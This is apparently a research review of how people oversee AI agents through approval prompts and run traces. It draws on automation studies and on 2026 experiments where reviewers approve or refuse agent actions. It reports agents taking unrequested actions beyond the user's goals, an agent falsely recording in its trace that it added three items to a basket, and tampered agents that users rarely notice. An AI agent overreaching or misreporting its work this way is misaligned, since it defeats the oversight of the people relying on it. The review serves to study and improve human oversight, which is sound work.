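Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested decision support tools for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen certified controllers, who guide aircraft on the long stretch between airports, worked simulated traffic on operational equipment. They used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts between aircraft, or a fuller tool that also let them try out a plan before adopting it. Controllers took turns as the radar controller and the data controller, who supports the radar controller and does more of the planning ahead.

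Controllers' awareness was lower with more automation and in heavier traffic, but the results for automation were mixed. On one reading, controllers were worse off with the partial tool than with either the full tool or paper. The SAGAT-style measures and the controllers' own ratings instead suggested that the full tool was worst, especially in heavy traffic. Data controllers also had lower awareness than radar controllers, even though radar controllers had the higher workload.

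Eye tracking showed that as automation increased, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool. Someone who answers approval prompts all day seems likely to shift their attention in a similar way, from the files and messages they are deciding about to the prompt, because that is where they make the decision.

Although the controllers' awareness fell, their work did not visibly get worse. Where expert observers' ratings differed between conditions, they were higher with lighter traffic and more automation. Performance may have held up because the tool was good and nothing in the scenarios required a controller to correct it. These were professionals on familiar equipment, but the tool was new to them, so Willems and Heiney could not say how the controllers would have used it after a year.

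Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments on people using automated systems in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of the work or takes on later stages of it. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though less clearly, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse.

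The losses seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information for the person to selecting the action. Nearly every agent with an approval prompt already selects the action. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" could list the branches, mark those with no recent activity and let the developer choose which to delete. If it instead proposes a finished delete command, it has selected the action, and the developer is left to check it.

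Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in nuclear power, using licensed operators and realistic control-room simulations. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that more automation did not bring the predicted pattern of better routine work together with poorer awareness and recovery. They had already argued in 2018 that researchers should consider abandoning levels of automation as a guide to design.

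Differences in training and working conditions could explain the disagreement. Licensed operators have years of training in how a plant behaves, so they may be able to work out what the automation has been doing from a few readings, whereas a student needs to have followed it throughout. Control rooms also have crews, alarms and written procedures, any of which could make up for what one person has missed, while a student working at a single screen has no such backup.

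The degree of automation may also be too crude a scale. Two systems with the same degree of automation can select the same action for the operator, but one may display its reasons and the plant's condition while the other shows only a result. There's no reason to expect the same loss of situation awareness from both. In a simple laboratory task the two designs may hardly differ because there is little to display, but in a control room the difference between them could outweigh any effect of the degree of automation.

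Another possible explanation for the nuclear result is that detecting a modest effect takes many crews, and researchers can seldom recruit enough because licensed operators are scarce. Operators' performance also depends on many things besides automation. Failing to find a trade-off under those conditions is weaker evidence against one than finding the opposite would be. A report from Idaho National Laboratory, which ran its own experiment in 2015, describes intermediate automation as a possible solution but says that many questions about awareness and workload remain open.

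Developers who approve their own agents' commands fall between the students and the nuclear operators. Many know the code well, which should help them reconstruct what an agent has been doing. But few have training in supervising machines comparable to a licensed operator's, and they usually work without a crew. A manager who approves payments for an agent she has never watched is closer to the students, even if she is senior.

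### Coming back to a task

The most important case in practice may be the approver who starts the agent, does something else for twenty minutes and then gets a prompt to approve an action. Research on automated driving covers a closely similar situation, because a car that drives itself for part of a trip sometimes has to prompt its driver to take over.

In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers responding to a non-emergency takeover request in their own time took between about 2 and 26 seconds. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers a deadline, those with 5 seconds' warning decided faster than those with 7 but generally handled the situation worse. A fast response is therefore poor evidence that the person understands the situation. The same caution applies to logs of how quickly users click "allow".

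A driver with their hands on the wheel may still not know what the traffic is doing. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) measured this knowledge separately by removing the driving task. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on an overhead map of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own.

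Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but only up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

The number of seconds drivers needed matters little for an approver, whose agent is paused, but the order in which they regained understanding deserves attention. A developer who comes back to a prompt can see within moments which folder the agent is in and which command it wants to run, and could easily feel that she has caught up. Working out what the command will change, and for whom, takes longer, and nothing on the screen shows when she has done it. Drivers learned the speeds by watching for longer, but a developer has to look beyond the prompt to find out where a file came from.

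Military researchers Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman studied how to help naval crews who monitor a map of aircraft and ships and often have to turn away to do something else. People are poor at noticing even large changes that happened while they were looking elsewhere, because the new picture looks as complete as the old one. For example, a ship that has changed course looks the same as one that was always on that course.

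*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), by St. John, Smallman and Daniel Manes, compared two aids for people returning to a monitoring task after an interruption. An explicit list of changes helped them recover, but a high-speed replay of what they had missed did not, despite its intuitive appeal. St. John and Smallman called their design CHEX, for "change history explicit". The software detects each significant change as it happens and adds it to a sortable table linked to the map.

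People watching a replay have to notice important changes as they go by, which is the task they were bad at in the first place. The list identifies the changes for them, leaving them to work out what the changes mean. In *Staying Up to Speed* (2008), St. John and Smallman generalised this into four design principles: detect changes automatically, notify people without interrupting them, let them see at a glance which changes matter most, and give them access to the context of each.

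Many agent interfaces show a scrolling record of everything the agent did, which is more like the replay than the list. A list of changes for the invoice task might have three entries: opened a vendor's note, created report.csv, and requested an email to the auditor. A returning user could take that in at once, and it would probably help them more than forty lines of log.

A change list would still leave out that report.csv holds raw rows. Naval software can pick out significant changes because its designers know beforehand what counts as one, such as an aircraft turning towards the ship or crossing a boundary. Whether copying some rows into a file is significant depends on what the user said at the start of the run. A change list for agents would have to connect each change to the user's restrictions, which would require something like the task state and lineage records that Hossain and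 colleagues specify. Without them, the software cannot identify the copying as more important than the other changes on the list.

Replay may also be worth reconsidering for people who approve agents' actions. New events keep happening while a naval operator watches a replay, but an approver whose only agent has stopped can read back through the run without missing anything. The list should keep its advantage for people who supervise several agents at once, since the other agents keep working while the approver catches up with one.

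### Failures that people can see

In most of these experiments, it was obvious that something had gone wrong because the expert system stopped giving advice, the computer handed control of the boxes to the student, or the car asked the driver to take over. Researchers then measured how fast or how well the person coped. An approval prompt gives no such signal, and a reviewer who misses a harmful request may never find out.

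Even within one experiment, people's responses can differ greatly depending on how much an event stands out. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), people drove with automation that sometimes failed. They responded quickly to anything that stood out, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian crossing the road or a car braking ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. An attachment with a plausible name does not stand out either, so a person approving an AI agent's actions could miss it.

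Experiments in which automation gives bad advice without warning come closer to the approver's position. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a supervisory control task, each with a different degree of automation. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Only the most automated one left people worse at doing the task by hand afterwards, which fits the results on recovery. Complacency and a tendency to follow wrong advice appeared at every degree of automation.

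In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined how this tendency develops. Seeing the aid fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it work well. Manzey and colleagues also distinguished between the ways people come to act on a wrong recommendation. Some do not check all the relevant information, some find that it contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

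A prompt that made checking easier would help only the first group. People who discount a contradiction already have the fact they need, and a fuller display would give them another reading to explain away. A study of approvals that records only whether reviewers opened the log would count the second and third groups as careful. This is one reason to ask reviewers what they understood as well as track what they looked at.

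Pilots and controllers also practise for failures in simulators, and experimenters usually trained even their student participants in the task. Most people who approve an agent's actions have had no practice in refusing them. An ordinary user may go months without seeing a harmful request, and would then have no memory of a failure to make her check the next request more carefully.

The older experiments put participants under time pressure, so they probably underestimate how well a reviewer does when she can stop and investigate. But the pressure also forced participants to act, and a slow or wrong response immediately affected their scores. A reviewer who feels no hurry may spend the extra time on her own work instead of checking the agent's run, then click "allow" when she returns to the window.

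## Experiments in which people approve or refuse a single agent action

In 2026 several researchers had people answer approval prompts, which give no sign that anything is wrong, and counted what they let through.

### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues ran the study most relevant to situation awareness, because they varied how much of an agent's run reviewers could see. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each volunteer judged 12 requests from agents working on email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's restrictions, and some came from runs of 12 steps. Sessions took about 20 minutes, and the volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

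The simplest interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third, the log, also showed the user's original authorization and listed the events of the run in time order. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues named the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them into a statement of what the action would do.

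| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension accuracy | Median time per decision | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

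The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, on which a higher number means more demanding work.

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with each addition. Most of the improvement, 22.5 of 30.8 percentage points, came from showing more facts on the screen, before any attempt to connect them. This supports the view that reviewers often approve harmful requests because the prompt leaves out facts they need.

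The log introduced the user's restriction and the run's history together, so the study cannot show how much the restriction would have helped on its own. An interface that showed the exact arguments and the restriction, but not the history, would have isolated the restriction's effect. It would also take much less work to build than a recorder of every event.

Volunteers with the richer interfaces also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% with the ledger against 8.3% with the short description. In a simple model where reviewers either work out the relevant facts or guess, the rates of unsafe approvals and mistaken refusals imply that volunteers worked out the facts on about 37% of prompts with the short description, 47% with exact arguments, 55% with the log and 62% with the ledger. Volunteers with the ledger were also more suspicious, approving 63% of requests when guessing, against 87%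 with the short description. If they had been no more suspicious than volunteers with the short description, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests instead of 24%.

Participants lose little by refusing requests in an experiment where half the requests are harmful and nobody is waiting for the result. If the same rates held in real work where 10 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, people would stop about three more harmful actions with the ledger than with the short description, but they would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. Real users would probably refuse less often, but they might also read less carefully.

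The ledger and the log also take longer to read than the short description. At the median speeds in the study, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description, 28 with the ledger and 32 with the log. Volunteers judging a dozen requests can spend half a minute on each, but a developer in the middle of other work may not do so.

### The four design principles behind the ledger

A log contains everything the reviewer needs, but the reviewer still has to connect the user's restriction, the earlier steps and the pending action. Hossain and colleagues derived four principles for helping reviewers make that connection.

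The interface should quote the user's original restriction verbatim. In the invoice task, "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen, so a user who comes back after an hour can judge the email without having to remember the instruction.

Each review should also apply only to the exact action shown. The tool, file and recipient on the screen should come from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's description, and the system should check again if the arguments change after the review. Otherwise, the software could execute a different action from the one the person approved.

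The ledger differs most from a log in that it combines earlier steps with the pending action to state the consequence. Directly above the buttons, the reviewer reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then a sentence explaining that the pending email would send that file to the approved auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. Hossain and colleagues wanted this because it leaves the judgement to a person, and because a verdict would have given the ledger a fact that the log lacked, which would have spoiled the comparison between the two.

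Hossain and colleagues consider it essential that reviewers can check every claim in a summary, because people may rely too much on a summary they can't verify. The interface highlights the recorded events that support each claim, lets the reviewer open them, and shows any gaps in the record.

The experiment tested these principles together. Since the log already quoted the restriction and showed the exact action, comparing the log with the ledger mainly tests the last two. The comparison does not test the risk the fourth principle is meant to limit, because the study assumed that the consequence statements volunteers read were correct. Hossain and colleagues suggest a next experiment that would show reviewers wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many notice.

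### How much the ledger added

If reviewers have the facts but fail to connect them, they should approve fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for the type of task, the length of the run, the order of trials and differences between people and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger (95% credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The data favour the ledger but are compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis and call it exploratory.

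Twenty people per interface were too few to show reliably whether the interfaces differed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual significance threshold, a study would need roughly 75 people per interface making six unsafe decisions each. In practice it would need more, because one person's decisions resemble each other.

The secondary results were mostly in the same direction. Comprehension was about five points higher with the ledger, though this interval also included zero, and the median decision was about five seconds faster. Volunteers also judged their own accuracy better with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower scores are better. Always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Volunteers scored 0.210 with the short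 description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger.

With the log, volunteers approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of 40 local ones (25%). With the ledger, they approved 22 of 80 (28%) and 7 of 40 (18%). Missing information cannot explain why they approved local violations, which can be recognized without the history, because both interfaces displayed the user's restriction and the exact arguments. The session was also too short to tire many people. Some volunteers with the log may have lost the relevant line among the others, and some may have read it without seeing why it mattered.

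Volunteers using the log approved about as many unsafe requests from 12-step runs (20 of 60) as from shorter ones (19 of 60). If their difficulty had been tracing a cause back through a long list, they should have made clearly more errors on the longer runs. However, the ledger's advantage came mainly from the longer runs, where volunteers using it approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests.

The ledger made no difference to violations that involved a dependency across several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 (23%) with each interface. Log users approved 36% of cumulative violations overall, so these cases were not unusually hard for them. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a one-sentence summary may be too compressed when data passes through several files on its way to the final action, and propose a small diagram of the lineage or a step-by-step derivation. With so few cases, the result mainly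 justifies another experiment.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Half the requests in that study were unsafe, whereas real users rarely meet a harmful request. A second experiment comes closer to real use. According to Anthropic's blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

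Random variation cannot explain a rate that low. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error is about two points either way.

Missing history cannot explain most of the misses either, because the danger was visible in the command, whatever the file's origin or the user's permissions. If reviewers either work out the facts or guess, as the model assumes, the share who understood cannot exceed the share who refused, so at most about one tester in seven recognised that the command was dangerous.

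This assumes that the testers knew enough to recognise a destructive command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text and as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A developer would normally recognise such a command, but people who test software for a living may or may not read shell commands easily. Anthropic published neither the commands nor the testers' level of experience.

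Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random.

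Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only the smaller part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command early on, when they had answered few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, or cared mainly about finishing the coding task they thought they were there to do. Some who approved the command might have refused it on their own machines.

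Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the 13.6% may have refused more commands of every kind. The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and uses the same post to announce that an automatic checker, which it claims blocked 89% of the same commands, will replace most prompts by default. The finding is still plausible, and the sample is by far the largest in any controlled test of approvals discussed here, but the evidence is the company's summary of its own test, without a paper that others could examine.

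### Players who were expecting a threat

The testers' poor result contrasts with that of people who knew what to look for. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the developer of a browser game, analyzes about 40,000 plays. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed a third of the threats on average, but only 11.7% of the commands that the developer classed as obviously destructive.

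Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the commands that the company called clearly dangerous. The testers and the players saw different commands, and some players probably knew the subject well, since they chose to play a security game. The wide gap between the two groups still suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one, and the testers perhaps had no reason to look for one.

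The game also roughly tests whether people use the history in front of them. Three of its threats ran a script with an ordinary-looking name. The command alone looked innocent, but the log directly above the prompt showed the script's suspicious contents, so these threats are close to cumulative violations. Players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that steal data or run hostile code. The 28.4% is a fairer comparison than the 11.7% for destructive commands, because the attacks have similar aims.

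Showing the relevant step on the screen was therefore not enough for half the players. The developer suspects that many did not read the log closely, and the time limit gave them good reason not to. They may instead have read it without connecting it to the name in the prompt. The game's results cannot distinguish between these explanations. There were also only three such commands, with miss rates from 44.9% to 64.7%, so the average depends heavily on which three the developer wrote.

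Players also blocked safe commands. Developers routinely run a command that clears out generated files, but players blocked it 45% of the time, presumably because deletion looks dangerous. Judging commands by their appearance leads people to block safe ones as well as approve dangerous ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

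### Actions that go beyond the task

A reviewer may also approve an unrequested action because she likes it, which makes it harder to say which approvals are wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day with stated goals. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 served the goals and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

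One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%), while 94.1% of the required actions went ahead. A participant who remembered the goals could have judged each action from its description, because there was no hidden chain of events.

The average includes one unusual case, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it. Without it, the group approved 66 of 204 unrequested actions, about 32%. Some participants may also have approved the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it, and it would be a mistake to count that as a failure of awareness. Yan separates what the task authorised from what the participant wanted, but the approvals alone do not show which of the two a person had in mind.

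In a second group, a model ran eight harmless actions automatically and sent ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, so participants saw fewer prompts and should have refused most of them. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who saw every action. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more selective, at least in a session of about 11 minutes, where fatigue had little time to develop. Participants probably did not know that the filter had raised the proportion of actions they should refuse.

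A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. They could choose to allow, forbid or ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions (66.8%). They reported feeling as much in control as the other participants did. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data cannot show why they approved more. The prompts they saw also depended on the rules they had written. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar among those who had been randomly assigned.

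### Noticing that something is wrong

Reviewers must suspect something before they refuse an action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people become suspicious when someone has tampered with the agent they are using. Each of the 303 participants completed three realistic tasks with an agent, in fields that included recruitment, medicine and programming, and then answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing.

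Among participants who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's responses and 25.0% of those who were interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious. Li and colleagues put the share who correctly identified the attack at 2.7%.

Like an approval prompt, the alert stops the work and requires a response, but it also carries a warning. Three-quarters of the people in the alert group still did not notice anything. Interruptions seem to help mainly when people can easily check the result. The share who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, both of which were easy to check. Travel planning and email took more work to check, and the share rose only from 7.9% to 15% and from 9.3% to 15%.

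These participants had worked with the agent throughout the task, so they were better placed to notice the problem than a manager who answers a prompt about a run she never saw. Few of them noticed it. Working with the agent evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice a problem, though these participants could follow only as much of the agent's work as the interface displayed.

Li and colleagues describe groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in their methods but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack, possibly because it includes anyone who noticed an attack in at least one task. Every task contained an attack, so the study did not measure how many people would report something unusual when there was none. Participants also did not approve or refuse a particular action, so the share who noticed an attack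 cannot be converted into a rate of unsafe approvals.

Li and colleagues also found that people with less trust in the agent during the task noticed more often (23.2% against 7.0%). They treat low trust as a predictor, but it could equally be a result, since people who have noticed something wrong will trust the agent less. Their claim that technical experts do worse is also based on small differences, such as 6.8% for experts against 9.6% for general users with the basic notice.

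### Which explanation each design can test

A reviewer may approve a harmful action because they lacked relevant facts, had the facts but did not connect them, or had become less attentive over time. Some experiments make it easier than others to distinguish these causes.

| Study | Share of requests that were harmful or unrequested | Where the evidence was | What the design can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
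| Hossain and colleagues | Half | Missing or shown, depending on the interface | Missing facts, and with less certainty unconnected facts |
| Anthropic | One per session | In the command | Worn-down attention, if position in the session was random |
| scalex.dev | About a third | In the command or the log above it | Whether people use a visible history under time pressure |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | In the stated goals and the description of the action | Whether fewer prompts lead to more refusals |
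| Li and colleagues | Every task | Varied by task | Whether warnings help people notice, but none of the three explanations directly |

Only Hossain and colleagues varied the facts given to reviewers, and their result is the best evidence that missing facts matter. Their sessions were too short and their harmful requests too common to reveal much about attention. Anthropic's test can show people failing to pay attention, because it used a single harmful prompt and put the danger in plain view. It doesn't cover cases where a poor display hides the danger even from an attentive reviewer.

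Comparing 55.0% with 86.4% is not a sound way to rank the explanations, because the rates come from different people, tasks and proportions of harmful requests. A study in which violations were both cumulative and rare might well produce a worse rate than either.

None of these studies settles whether having followed the earlier steps helps a person judge the next one, which is the central question of the out-of-the-loop problem. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment on agents that varied this. Yan's comparison comes closest. One group decided on every action themselves, while a model handled some of the steps for the other group. The first group approved fewer unrequested actions, but the difference was only about six points, the mix of prompts also differed between the groups, and participants hardly needed to remember earlier steps to judge an action.

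Other studies vary related factors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of error. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, a silent defect that passed the checks, or an obvious failure. They often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, and readily caught the obvious failures. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) varied the timing of checks, comparing a schedule of confirmations during a task with a single check at the end.

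A direct test would give everyone the same final prompt and randomly assign them to watch the run, start it and leave, or arrive only when the prompt appeared. Earlier events would make the request harmful in half the runs, while the identical request would be harmless in the other half. Without a display of the history, people who had not watched could only guess, so any advantage for those who had watched would show how much following the run helps. The navigation study by Endsley and Kiris gives some reason to expect a small advantage.

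## Experiments in which reviewers could see the agent's whole run

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw a log of the agent's run still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, although every fact they needed was on the screen. Other researchers gave people fuller records, with screenshots, the agent's reasons or all the code it had written, and measured whether they could find what had gone wrong. Most of these people were judging finished work instead of answering an approval prompt. That is easier because they can inspect the result, but harder because nothing directs them to a particular step.

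### The cost of reading a run

Trained readers also find it hard to identify the errors in a run. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of where long runs go wrong, annotators who had practised on other runs reviewed 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total, or about 27 each. Three annotators marked each run independently and cited evidence for every error. Their agreement about which steps were wrong was 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An approver usually has no such practice and doesn't know whether anything has failed, but she only has to decide whether one call is allowed.

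Reading a whole run also takes time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of runs by several cooperating agents on industrial tasks, human reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of 39 seconds per decision with the log. At the auditors' pace, 50 prompts from 50 different runs would take about 7 to 10 hours. A developer whose prompts all come from one run could read it once and then look only at the new steps, but a manager who approves payments for many agents could not save time this way.

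### Missed errors in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent's trace includes the plan, each action with a description, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live, and the agent asks for approval before an irreversible action. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

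In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone with several agents might. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

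In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. The system had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Following a run can evidently help, but here it depended on luck because participants had two other tasks to watch.

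The wrong pizza order shows that a reviewer can also read a whole trace and still be wrong about the task state, if the trace consists partly of the agent's own account. The trace recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket held two. Someone who reads "exported the summary totals" before approving the invoice email would also be relying on the agent's account.

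Eight participants said they would want to leave the agent running and come back later, but most found the trace too wordy and repetitive to catch up from. One said that after missing something as it happened, "it's hard for me to go back". Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Some participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments with decision aids also discounted relevant information they had.

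Four participants also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent called them back to approve an action, because a request can be mostly right. If reviewers can only approve or reject, one who dislikes a single detail has to accept it or reject the whole step.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer, with links to screenshots as citations. The third, which they call a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made.

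Participants imagined that they had set the task and returned to find it finished. They judged whether the answer was correct, or replied that there was too little information to tell. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
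| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The 39% and 65% figures are based on only 23 judgements each (9 and 15 of 23). Each kind of summary also had its own questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People took longer with the requirements and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart. The study is therefore better evidence about how people make mistakes than about which summary is best.

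Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They were comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that does something strange, but it doesn't catch one that takes the usual steps and misreads a page. For example, "Opened the aquarium's site, looked up the prices, multiplied by four visits, subtracted" would describe the run whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it.

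If a flowchart shows two different runs the same way, even a careful reader can't tell them apart, just as she couldn't if their approval prompts were identical. But a flowchart contains far more than a prompt, so it may make her feel that she has checked the run.

Seeing the evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was support "for all the criteria that I can think of". Others looked at only some of the screenshots when a claim had several. A list of actions has no entry for a source the agent never opened or a price it never found, so participants had to notice for themselves what was missing. The requirements list made some of these gaps visible, and one participant ranked it first because the other two had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

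But without the order of events, some people felt lost, and one said the context was "very torn apart". They wanted to know what the agent did and when, even though that knowledge sometimes misled them.

### Faster and more confident, but just as often wrong

The third study combined these lessons in one interface, which kept the full trace, added the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each entry to the passage or part of a screenshot that supported it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the plain trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

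Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants with the new interface were faster on the errors they caught (g = −0.65), barely more accurate overall (g = 0.18), and more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85). The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

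| | Plain trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time on errors caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy, from 73% to 77%, came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the plain trace but accepted with the better display. They accepted the same number of wrong answers with both. For someone approving actions, this is equivalent to an unsafe approval rate that stayed at 46%.

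With 12 participants, the other effects are uncertain. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the saving over all answers was smaller (g = −0.29). The interval for extra confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do for an ordinary request. This probably narrowed the difference between the interfaces.

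The ticks probably caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts where they could be sure, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, volunteers judged their own accuracy better with the consequence statements than with the log, but those statements were always correct. The two results are compatible if a summary's effect depends on where its claims come from. A summary that a trusted recorder builds from events can help a reviewer see what happened, whereas one built from the agent's account repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them more convincing. Nobody has compared the two kinds of summary on the same task.

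### Checks that find nothing

The people who accepted wrong answers still opened screenshots, recalculated sums and spent about four minutes on each answer. Dissanayake and colleagues examined this kind of failure in more detail, separating what reviewers believed about their checking from what they did and which errors they caught.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some skipped checks deliberately, because the work was unimportant or they were in a hurry, while others realised only later that they had not been evaluating anything. One described long exchanges made up of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Someone answering approval prompts can also respond often while knowing little about what the agent is doing.

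In the experiment, 36 participants who knew basic Python each had the agent build six small functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, visibly failed a set of automatic checks for two, and contained a silent defect in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants had everything they needed to find the silent defects, since they could read the requirements and the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

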